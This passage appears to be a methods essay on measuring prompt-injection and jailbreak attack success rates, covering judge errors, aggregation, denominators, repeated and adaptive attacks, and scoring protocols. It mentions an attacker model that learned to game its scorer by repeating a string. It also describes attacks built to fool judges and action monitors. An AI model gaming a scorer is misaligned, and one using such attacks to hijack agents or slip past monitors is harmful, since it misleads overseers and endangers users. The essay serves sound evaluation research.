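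Long logs may explain part of the contrast with *PISmith*, but the choice of runs also explains part of it. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 of their 219 annotated runs from cases where the three judges had disagreed, though such cases made up only 9.1% of the shared runs. A single judge is more likely to be wrong in these cases, so the 40% miss rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. Even so, the single judge was not very consistent, repeating its verdict on only 90.2% of the 388 runs it scored twice.

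A majority vote doesn't help when judges make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on responses to a particular request but contradicted the human labels. The result for injection transcripts is more encouraging because the researchers compared the majority vote with human judgments, not just with other judges, but it covers only one benchmark and one rubric.

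*ASPI* (2026), a study of agents that ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous, reports agreement by condition. On questions about the attack, agreement between the judge and people had a kappa of 0.905 overall and 0.873 in the condition where the agent asks the user. In another condition, two judges agreed perfectly, but almost no attacks succeeded there. Agreement on failures doesn't show that the judges would recognise a success, so the TPR for that condition is unknown.

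Agreement was much lower on whether the agent had done the user's task, with a kappa of 0.540 between the judge and people and 0.505 among the people themselves. So when a defence is said to lower the ASR without reducing usefulness, the ASR may have been measured fairly reliably and usefulness poorly.

### When the judge reads the attack

A judge that reads the full transcript also reads the attack, whose wording can influence the verdict even if it wasn't written to do so. If the attack presents forwarding the travel plan as normal office procedure, it could lead the judge to conclude that the assistant was just doing its job. An attack that describes the file as already sent could lead the judge to report a success when nothing was sent.

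Attacks aimed at judges can be very effective. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Li and colleagues in which such attacks could make judges classify every harmful output as safe. It also cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

A shared judge can still favour one attack over another, because its error rates depend on the attack's wording. Suppose attacks A and B both have a true success rate of 30%, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts as successes for each. It recognises 90% of A's successes but only 60% of B's, because B's wording makes the forwarded file look authorised. The expected measured success rates are then 30.5% for A and 21.5% for B. A researcher would conclude that B's wording makes the assistant safer, when it only makes the judge more likely to miss a successful attack.

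Comparisons of defences have a related problem. If a defence deletes the attack text before the agent reads it, the text may also be missing from the transcript. The judge then reads the attack only in the undefended runs, so those are the only verdicts the attack can influence.

State checks avoid this because they don't interpret the attack as language. *GitInject* (2026), which tests AI tools in software development pipelines, queries GitHub to check whether the agent posted a specific comment or merged a change. Its developers, like AgentDojo's, prefer such checks because a successful injection can't hijack them. They use a judge when GitHub's state doesn't show whether the attack succeeded, as when an attack gets an AI reviewer to overlook a malicious change. In those cases, they also run the reviewer without the attack to see whether it would have found the problem.

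If a code-based check searches for a marker in text that an attacker can write, the attacker can manipulate the result by supplying the marker. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), forged evidence changed the verdict of a marker rule in every case. The same kind of attack changed the judges' verdicts in at most 20% of cases and had no effect on three of the five judges' verdicts.

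State checks can also have unequal errors. Nguyen and colleagues compared their judge with the scripts that check each container, and the two disagreed on 10.8% of runs. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, only the judge flagged a compromise. The researchers read 50 of the disputed cases. Most of those flagged only by the judge were partial compliance, where the agent adopted the attacker's goal but didn't finish. Most of those flagged only by the scripts were coincidences, where an action the agent would have taken anyway matched the script's pattern.

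Both kinds of disagreement probably depend on the model. A weak agent may often start on the attacker's goal and fail, while a capable one completes more actions of every kind and has more chances to match a pattern by accident. This may be why two models change places:

| | ASR by judge | ASR by scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |

The Llama model's ASR is 17.3 points higher than GPT-5.4's by the judge but 3.4 points lower by the scripts, even though each scorer applied the same rule to both models. Changing the scorer can therefore reverse even a 17-point gap, especially when one scorer counts attempts and the other checks for results. Applying the scripts to the attack-free runs would show how many of GPT-5.4's apparent compromises are coincidences.

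## Attempts, denominators and aggregation

Even if a scorer judges every run correctly, the harness still has to combine the verdicts into an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the email assistant forwards the travel plan on the third try but not on the first two. A harness that requires only one success counts the goal as achieved, while one that averages the three tries counts a third of a success. Aggregation is part of the scoring rule, so conditions being compared need the same aggregation as well as the same judge.

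### Four ways to add up the same runs

Suppose a tester tries two attack templates on the email assistant, making three attempts with each template for each of five attacker goals. The verdicts appear in order, with 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one.

| Attacker goal | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the travel plan | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Delete an invoice | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
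| Accept a fake invitation | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Mark a warning as read | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Change the email signature | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The one-attempt rate uses only a template's first attempt on each goal. The average over attempts is the total number of successes divided by the total number of attempts. Success on at least one of $k$ attempts counts a goal as achieved if any of the template's $k$ attempts worked, and any-template success counts it if any attempt with any template worked.

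| Aggregation | Template A | Template B | Both templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% | |
| Average over attempts | 4/15 = 27% | 5/15 = 33% | 9/30 = 30% |
| At least one of three attempts | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% | |
| Any template | | | 4/5 = 80% |

The same 30 verdicts give success rates from 20% to 80%, and which template scores higher depends on how the verdicts are aggregated. Template B succeeds fairly reliably on two goals, so it scores higher on the first attempt and on average. Template A succeeds only occasionally, but on three goals, so it scores higher when one success in three attempts is enough.

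If every goal gets the same number of attempts and the attacker doesn't learn from one attempt to the next, the first-attempt rate and the average both estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The average is less noisy because it uses all the data. The other two rates instead measure how many goals an attacker can reach with several attempts.

Published work sometimes uses the same name for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means success with any attack on a given goal in one jailbreak study and the ASR of the best single template in another. With three tries each, the first definition gives 80% in the example and the second gives 60%.

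In their fixed-template results, Zhang and colleagues appear to count a pair of user task and attacker goal as a success if any of the seven templates works. Each model faced 910 trials in AgentDojo with untrusted content as text, but every reported ASR corresponds to a whole number of the 130 pairs. If so, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 90.0% could mean that anywhere from 12.9% to 90.0% of individual attempts succeeded. For their stronger attacks, the researchers state that they report the union of everything their automated and human attackers found. The jump in Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR from 1.5% to 97.6% may therefore reflect more attempts as well as better attacks. The comparison between text and images doesn't have this problem, because the researchers replayed the same pool of attacks in both forms.

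### How repetition raises a rate

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 39.5% chance in 50, and a 98.1% chance in 392.

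Generation Exploitation, the jailbreak method by Huang and colleagues, collects 392 responses for each request. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG, the string-search method, on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that GCG had only one response to each request, produced with the last string from a 500-step search.

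If every request were equally hard and the responses were independent, a 0.56% chance of success per response would give an ASR of 0.89 over 392 responses. The two published figures therefore don't show which method works better when both get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, by testing 392 of the 500 strings from its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much the extra responses mattered. Huang and colleagues had argued that certain decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word, make it more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 such settings. With a single response per request, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings. When one success in 49 responses was enough to count, the ASR rose as the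 settings made the output more random, so most of the apparent effect of the settings depended on repeated sampling.

A study by Chu and colleagues had a similar mismatch between its jailbreaks and its baseline. The jailbreaks had about 50 attempts on each request, while the plain requests had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the reported ASR was 0.88 for the best jailbreak and 0.31 for plain requests, a gap of 57 points. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave plain requests 50 tries too, with a highly random setting, the ASR was the 0.83 mentioned earlier. Their different judge rules out an exact comparison, but repetition could account for most of the original gap. (A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated tries too, so both of the high figures may be inflated.)

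Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports how often a jailbreak succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts also show that it beats sampling the plain request $k$ times. A tougher baseline is Best-of-N, which randomly changes the request before each try. In a prompt-injection test that uses emails, the equivalent of the plain request would be a bare instruction in the email, tried as many times as the elaborate attack.

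The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so their success rates don't show how current systems would perform. The methodological point still applies to any test that gives one condition more attempts than another.

### Goals that are not equally hard

The formula has a single $p$, but some attacker goals are much harder than others. If goal $i$ has its own success chance $p_i$, the expected ASR over $n$ goals is

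$$\text{ASR}(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The expected ASR over $k$ attempts is lower than the result of putting the average $p$ into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, unless $k$ is 1 or all the goals are equally hard. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the other half. The average $p$ is 10%, so the formula gives 65.1% for ten attempts. But the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89.3% for each goal in the first half and zero for the rest, so the expected ASR is 44.6%.

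Extra tries don't help the attacker on impossible goals, and on easy goals many of them come after the attacker has already succeeded. If each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $k$ is above 1, this function is concave in $p$, meaning that each further increase in $p$ raises it by less. By Jensen's inequality, its average across goals is therefore never higher than its value at the average $p$.

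This also explains the results of the experiment with decoding settings. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. The average stayed almost the same, but more requests had some chance of success, and over 49 tries even a small chance per try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success.

Current prompt-injection results show the effect of unequal difficulty too. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model), Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Applying the independent formula to the one-attempt rates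 gives a higher figure than the measured one each time:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5. Its one-attempt rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, for which the formula gives 2.2% to 3.7%. But the figures are based on few successes. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, a rate of 0.2% means only about two succeeded.

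Sol's numbers could come from a benchmark whose scenarios vary widely in difficulty. For example, if attempts succeeded 13.9% of the time in 22.4% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the ASR would be 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15. Many other mixtures fit equally well, but if attempts were independent, scenarios of equal difficulty could not produce these numbers.

The gap between predicted and measured attack success rates (ASRs) grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark measured ASRs of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If every attempt were independent and had a 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would be 38.2% for 10 attempts and 99.2% for 100. Extrapolating from the one-attempt rate would therefore have predicted success on almost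 every attack goal within 100 attempts, but attackers failed on more than a third.

Comparisons between models change with $k$ as well. Anthropic describes Sol as 10 times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked, which is right for 15 attempts. For one attempt, the ratio of the rounded figures is about 15. With enough attempts, it would approach the ratio between the shares of scenarios in which each model has any weakness at all. (The systems weren't tested in quite the same form either: Anthropic ran Claude without added safeguards, while the public version of Sol may have had some.)

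Anthropic's tables for its own adaptive tests give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. With extended thinking and 200 attempts per scenario, Opus 5 had almost the same attack success rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) as in computer use (0.54%). The successes in coding came from 13 of 40 scenarios, but in computer use they all came from one scenario out of 14. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about two-thirds of the scenarios in each test would be expected to have at least one. An adaptive attacker may also reuse whatever worked, so the attempts probably weren't independent even within a scenario.

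A defence can appear to help on one of the two measures and hurt on the other. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The attempt-level ASR fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 successes to 33 in 8,000 attempts, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes could easily be chance, so neither is good evidence that the probes helped or hurt this model.

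Different aggregation methods might also help explain why two tests rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average ASRs for indirect injections as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna was the least robust, with an ASR of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. A model could have a low average ASR and still be weak in many scenarios. However, the two tests also used different attacks and environments, so the conflict can't be attributed to aggregation alone.

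The number of attempts should match the claim. An attacker who can get only one email to one assistant has one attempt, and the one-attempt success rate measures that risk. An attacker who can write to thousands of assistants needs only one of them to obey, although Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection. A claim that one model is safer than another should include the number of attempts, and it is stronger if the models rank the same for one attempt and for many.

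### What goes in the denominator

An average over attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions, and the published rates use attempts as the denominator.

An earlier competition on the same platform produced an even wider range of success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or about 3.4%. Attackers broke every model at least once on every type of behaviour, so the ASR by behaviour was 100%. The paper's table also gives an average ASR of 12.7%. This can't be a share of the 1.8 million attempts, because it would require about 229,000 successes. The paper defines the rate as successes divided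 by user sessions, so the difference could arise if many sessions contained several attempts.

Participants in these competitions could also choose which scenarios to attack, so pooling all the attempts gives the most weight to the most popular scenarios. Suppose attackers succeed in 9 of 90 attempts on one scenario and 5 of 10 on another. The pooled ASR is 14%, but the average of the two scenarios' rates (10% and 50%) is 30%. Both figures are correct, but if participants favoured different scenarios for different models, differences between the models' pooled ASRs would partly reflect those preferences.

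Three of the 13 models in the study by Dziemian and colleagues don't accept images, so their ASRs leave out the computer-use scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 16.2% in those scenarios and 8.9% in the tool-use ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have the highest overall ASR without the computer-use scenarios, but with a much smaller lead. A fair comparison with the three text-only models would use only the scenarios that every model in the comparison was tested on.

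Contest rules can affect the numerator too. For its Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic ran a contest in which each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. The ASR over all valid attempts was 0.19%. A participant who succeeded on the twentieth try added 19 failures and one success, and couldn't raise the rate by submitting the same attack again, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often an attack works once someone has found it.

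The ASR also depends on how invalid runs are counted. A run may crash, or the model may produce output that the harness can't read as an action. In 2024, InjecAgent reported two versions of the ASR, one that divides successes by valid outputs and one that divides them by all outputs. The second version counts invalid outputs as resistance. A third option is to count only the runs in which the agent read the injection.

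Suppose a tester runs two email assistants 100 times each, with these results:

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 60 | 96 |
| Valid runs in which the assistant read the injection | 50 | 60 |
| Successful attacks | 18 | 24 |
| ASR, all runs | 18% | 24% |
| ASR, valid runs | 30% | 25% |
| ASR, runs in which the assistant read the injection | 36% | 40% |

Y appears more vulnerable when the denominator is all runs, X when it is valid runs, and Y again when it is only the runs in which the assistant read the injection. The assistants and the scorer are the same in every row. Using all runs favors X because its 40 crashes count as resistance. Using valid runs favors Y because they include runs in which the assistant never opened the hostile message, which happened often with Y.

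The right denominator again depends on the hypothesis. A company that wants to know how often attacks would succeed in everyday use should include runs in which the assistant never opens the message, as well as crashes if they would also happen in deployment. A researcher who wants to know how readily a model obeys an injection should use only the runs in which the model read it. Anthropic avoids the problem in its browser test by selecting environments in which the model always views the attack.

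Counting only the runs in which the agent read the injection can hide the benefit of a defence. If a filter stops the assistant from opening 90% of hostile emails but has no effect on the rest, the ASR among opened emails stays the same, even though the filter has prevented 90% of the successful attacks. The emails that get through may also be unusual, perhaps because they look the most innocent, so the ASRs with and without the filter would be measured on different sets of attacks.

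Dropping invalid runs has a similar weakness when the attack causes them. A string of odd characters might often break the assistant's output format without getting it to follow the injected instruction. If the harness excludes those runs, it removes mostly failures, so the attack looks more successful than a plainly worded one whose failures produce valid output and are counted.

Invalid runs matter even more when a goal gets several attempts. If each valid attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is 79.4%. If five of the 15 crash, it falls to 65.1%. An unreliable target will therefore seem safer than a reliable one with the same weakness. Replacing crashed runs until every goal has 15 valid attempts removes this bias, provided the crashes are unrelated to the attack.

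If the tester doesn't know why some runs were invalid, they can calculate the ASR twice, counting those runs first as failed attacks and then as successful ones. Assistant X's ASR would lie between 18% and 58%, and Assistant Y's between 24% and 28%. Because these ranges overlap, the tester has to find out why X crashed 40 times before ranking the assistants by vulnerability.

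## Attacks that learn from a scorer

Freezing the attacks before the measurement makes comparisons fairer, but it can also make a target look much safer than it is, because real attackers reword their message and try again when an assistant ignores it. As *AutoPI* points out, a fixed set measures robustness to a frozen distribution of attacks, and most published attack success rates (ASRs) for prompt injection still come from fixed sets.

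### What a fixed list misses

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on AgentDojo with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version of the model had resisted earlier attacks well. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for it on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment, then tested them on held-out user tasks. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

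The tasks were new, so the attacks can't have succeeded just by fitting the tasks used to develop them. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. In a separate experiment, CAISI tried the same attacks 25 times on each of five attacker goals, without rewriting them between tries. Repetition alone raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) automated the adaptation of attacks to defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 InjecAgent cases, with agents based on two small open-weight models. For each defence, they used GCG or a related search to find a string that would make the defended agent call the attacker's tool. Plain injections against the Vicuna 7B agent had an attack success rate (ASR) of 56% without a defence and as little as 12%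 with one. The adaptive attacks had an ASR above 50% for every tested combination of agent and defence.

Some of that increase could come from adding any optimised string, whether or not it was adapted to the defence. Zhan and colleagues checked this for two defences by testing strings optimised against the undefended agent. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish GCG tends to produce. The other used a model to paraphrase the external text before the agent read it.

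| Defence | Agent | ASR, string optimised without the defence | ASR, string optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Adapting to the defence added between 26 and 52 points.

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12. For the injection defences, the researchers ran an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, AgentDojo's fixed template had an ASR of 28% and the search reached 99%. On GPT-5 Mini, the template had an ASR of 0% even without a defence,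 but the search reached 75%. Human competitors collectively did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

These results don't cover defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. The researchers left them out because attacks on most of the selected cases would have been certain to fail.

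The comparison with the template also changes two things at once, because the search adapts its text and can try hundreds of versions, while the template is a single fixed text. Figures from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, help separate adaptation from repetition. The attacker gets up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the benchmark's original injection. Against GPT-5.5, the original succeeded on 0.49% of tasks, and the ASR after adaptation was 65.23%. Repeating the original 64 times, with independent tries, would have given an expected ASR of at most 27%. The 0.49% is uncertain because it represents only five successes, but even a rate of 1.1% would give no more than 51%, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the result.

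For Claude Sonnet 5, the original injection's success rate was 2.05%, and the ASR after adaptation was 30.66%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 73%, so repetition could in principle account for the whole increase. This is a good reason to state the attempt budget behind each ASR, as *AutoPI* advises.

### Searches also find the scorer's mistakes

If an adaptive search runs the final scorer after every try and stops at the first "success", each try is another chance for a scoring error.

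Suppose an attack never works, and the final scorer has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% with independent errors. By the formula for repeated attempts, the expected ASR is still 1% after one try, 9.6% after 10 and 63% after 100.

The distortion is worst for robust targets. Suppose the scorer also recognises every real success. If each try has a 10% chance of working, about 8% of reported successes are false. If each try has a 0.1% chance, about 91% are false. After 100 tries against the more robust target, the expected reported ASR is 67%, although real successes would occur on only 9.5% of goals. The weaker target would have an ASR of nearly 100% with or without the errors, so the comparison would greatly understate the benefit of the stronger defence.

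Even a very accurate scorer can inflate the measured success rate if the attack search depends on it. The search in *BrowseSafe++* stops when a goal verifier confirms success. Over 64 independent tries, a false positive rate of 0.57% would be enough to produce Claude Sonnet 5's 30.66% success rate with no real successes. This calculation isn't evidence that the verifier made such errors, but a check on a few dozen runs could easily miss a rate that low.

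Scoring errors are often correlated, which can make the problem smaller or larger. If a scorer scores only one unusual phrasing incorrectly, most searches will never trigger the error. But a search that finds the phrasing will keep it, and a generator that learns from the scores will produce more attacks like it.

In an experiment for *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker model could choose both the phrase that the target was supposed to output and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated string. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure that it didn't exploit weaknesses in the scoring. That check matters especially for two jailbreak defences, against which attacks had success rates of 98% and 100% on HarmBench, because the searches for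 those attacks used a HarmBench classifier's output as part of the feedback score.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which presents a defence for agents that load add-on skills, also reports judge errors that inflate ASRs. The researchers used one judge to build the dataset and another for the final evaluation, and hand-checked equal numbers of predicted successes and predicted failures from each. They agreed with 94% of the dataset judge's verdicts and 98% of the evaluation judge's, and every disagreement was a false success. Because predicted successes made up half of each sample, about 12% of the dataset judge's predicted successes were false, compared with 4% for the evaluation judge.

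Researchers can correct for such errors if people label some of the flagged outputs. A jailbreak study, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), estimates the judge's precision $\hat p$, the share of flagged outputs that are real successes. If the judge flagged $K_z$ outputs for goal $z$, the corrected ASR over $B$ goals is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}\big]$$

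With a precision of 30%, a goal with one flagged output counts as 0.30 of a success, and a goal with five counts as 0.83. The correction lowered the measured attack success rates, especially for the more robust model, but the new attack still clearly outperformed the method it extends. The formula assumes that errors on the same goal are independent, so it would overestimate success if five nearly identical outputs had the same flaw.

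Precision can also depend on the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for jailbreaks based on repeated sampling, such as Best-of-N, a single flagged response is weak evidence of a real success.

### Search, freeze, rerun

A harness can let the generator adapt and still avoid most of this selection, as long as it measures the attacks on runs that played no part in the search:

1. **Search.** The generator tries attacks on the target with the help of a feedback scorer. The harness logs every try, including the failures.
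2. **Freeze.** For each goal, the harness picks one attack by a rule set in advance, such as the highest feedback score, and stores its hash. If nothing seemed to work, it freezes the best failed attack so that the goal stays in the denominator.
3. **Rerun.** The harness starts a clean environment and runs the target on the frozen attack again, for a number of runs also set in advance.
4. **Score.** The final scorer evaluates only the new runs. The report gives the search budget as well as the ASR.

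With one rerun per goal, the expected attack success rate (ASR) for the attack that never works falls from 63% to 1%, because the final scorer has only one chance per goal to make a mistake.

A rerun also changes what the ASR measures. Suppose a test has 100 goals. The target obeys any attack half the time on 20 of them and never on the other 80. The final scorer misses no successes and has an FPR of 1%, again with independent errors. The search gets up to 100 tries per goal.

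| Measurement | Expected ASR | Value without scoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search that stops when the final scorer reports success | 71% | 20% |
| One rerun of the frozen attack | 11% | 10% |
| Ten reruns, at least one success | 28% | 20% |
| Ten reruns, at least two successes | 20% | 20% |

A single rerun estimates how often an attack works once someone has found it. Ten reruns better estimate how many goals an attacker could reach, but the scorer's errors accumulate again if one success is enough to count a goal as reached. Requiring two successes nearly removes the errors in this example. It would also exclude real attacks that work only rarely, so the cutoff should depend on how reliable an attack must be to matter.

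An attacker who needs the travel plan only once doesn't care whether the same email would work again. To measure that risk, the harness can keep the search run that the feedback scorer marked as a success and have a separate final scorer evaluate it. This correctly counts cases where the target happened to obey once, and it removes the feedback scorer's mistakes unless the final scorer makes them too.

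The search involves chance, so a comparison of two search methods should repeat the whole search. *Divide and Inject* reports three independent searches with each of two methods on four models. The standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 points, and the same method had the higher average on all four models. All the searches used the same 81 pairs of task and objective, so this spread doesn't show how the attacks would do on new tasks. CAISI used held-out user tasks to test that.

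### What a real attacker can see

A test can keep the final scorer out of the search and still give the generator feedback. In the email example, the attacker owns the outside address and can see whether the travel plan arrives. The assistant may also send a reply that shows how it understood the message. If the attacker has access to the same assistant, he can test his wording on his own account first. A realistic test should give the generator the same information.

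A real attacker can't see the verdict of the judge that scores the test, and fooling that judge doesn't get him the file he wants to steal. The generator should therefore not be able to query the final scorer. An exact check of whether the file reached the attacker's address is an exception, because a real attacker would also know whether the file arrived, and the check makes few mistakes that the generator could exploit.

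A defence's own detector is part of the target, so trying to fool it is fair. *The Attacker Moves Second* gave its search each detector's confidence score and its decision to flag or pass the text. A real attacker who can run the detector may have both, but a closed product might reveal only that the attack failed. Knowledge of the defence matters too. Against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and compares the tool calls, the search reached an ASR of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how the defence worked, and 95% with full information.

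The adaptive attack in *PIArena* uses an attacker model to rewrite injections based on several kinds of feedback. If the defence detects or removes the injection, the model makes it stealthier. If the injection gets through but the target ignores it, the model makes it more forceful. A real attacker might see a rejection message, but for defences that clean the text, the attack uses the cleaned version, which an outsider normally couldn't see. The attack also uses a judge's verdict on whether the target completed the injected task. If the same judge supplies the reported verdicts, the attack gets feedback from the final scorer as well as the target.

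*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies in advance what the attacker knows. In its protocol for defences that check an agent's actions, the attacker knows the security policy and can optimise attacks against the monitor that enforces it.

Such a test needs a final scorer that is separate from the monitor. Otherwise, an attack that gets past the monitor by making a harmful action look harmless could get past the scorer in the same way, and the harness would record a successful hijack as a failed attack. Using the same model for both roles would therefore make the defence look better, which is the opposite of what happens when the attack search shares the final scorer.

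Human attackers can have unrealistic access too. Competitors in the human contest for *The Attacker Moves Second* could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and after each submission they learned whether AgentDojo's check had counted it as a success. The check sometimes failed, and human judges then decided appeals. This setup is useful for showing whether a weakness exists, but less useful for estimating how quickly an outsider would find it. The same applies to the attacks by Zhan and colleagues, who assumed full access to the agent's model, the defence and the prompts.

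### How separate is a separate scorer?

Using one scorer to guide the search and another to measure the result helps only if they make different mistakes. In jailbreak experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the attack success rate was only modestly lower when a separate scorer chose one of 49 responses than when the final judge examined them all.

The difference between the two ASRs comes from requests where the judge flagged at least one response but not the one the separate scorer chose. Some of these may be false positives that the separation removed, and others may be real successes that the separate scorer passed over. The difference is therefore an upper limit on the number of false successes removed. It doesn't include mistakes that the two scorers share, so a small difference doesn't by itself show that letting the final judge select the response does little harm.

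The two scorers are likely to share mistakes because their training was so similar. Suppose that all 49 responses to each request are harmless and each scorer has an FPR of 1%. If the judge examines all of them, the expected ASR is 39%. If a separate scorer with independent errors chooses one response, the expected ASR falls to 1%. If the two scorers make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 39%.

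Human labels for the chosen responses would show how often both scorers were wrong. The experiment scored responses that had been used in the selection, so it tests the effect of a separate scorer but not of a rerun.

Adding more judges can reveal a permissive scorer. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, compares each method's self-reported ASR with the rate at which three judges all agree that it succeeded. The rate fell most for FITD and CoA, two methods that had used permissive yes-or-no judges. Some drop was expected because requiring more judges to agree can only lower a rate, but the unequal drops suggest that part of the apparent gap between the methods came from their judges. For a prompt-injection test, a state check would often be a better second scorer than another judge.

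### Graded feedback and a binary verdict

The feedback scorer and the final scorer also have different requirements. A report needs a clear verdict on each run, but a generator learns little from a long series of failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* observes that a binary score would make its method close to a random search, because a near miss would get the same score as a hopeless attempt.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* solves this with partial credit. An attack earns 0.4 points for the right tool and up to 0.6 for the arguments, and only totals above 0.99 count as successes. The 0.6 is split equally among the arguments. A tenth of each argument's share is for including it under the right name, and the rest is for its value. Text values earn credit according to how many characters they share with the correct text.

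Suppose the email assistant's mail tool has two text arguments, for the file and the recipient. Each is then worth 0.3 points.

| What the assistant does next | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary without calling a tool | 0 | Failure |
| Calls the mail tool without either argument | 0.40 | Failure |
| Attaches the right file but gives no recipient | 0.70 | Failure |
| Attaches the right file but gets one letter of a 20-character address wrong | 0.97 | Failure |
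| Attaches the right file and gives the right address | 1.00 | Success |

The first four rows all get the same binary verdict, so the generator needs the graded score to choose which of those attacks to keep improving. Partial scores don't count toward the ASR as long as the cutoff is high enough. A cutoff of 0.95 would be too low, because the email to the wrong address would count as a success.

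Even with partial credit, the scorer misses some errors. An address with two letters swapped scores 1.00 because the rule ignores character order, so the generator gets no signal to improve that attack, and the final verdict is wrong too. If the assistant repeats the mistake in a rerun, the rule will count it as a success again. Rerunning an attack deals with random errors, but a consistent error like this one requires a different check, such as an exact comparison of the addresses.

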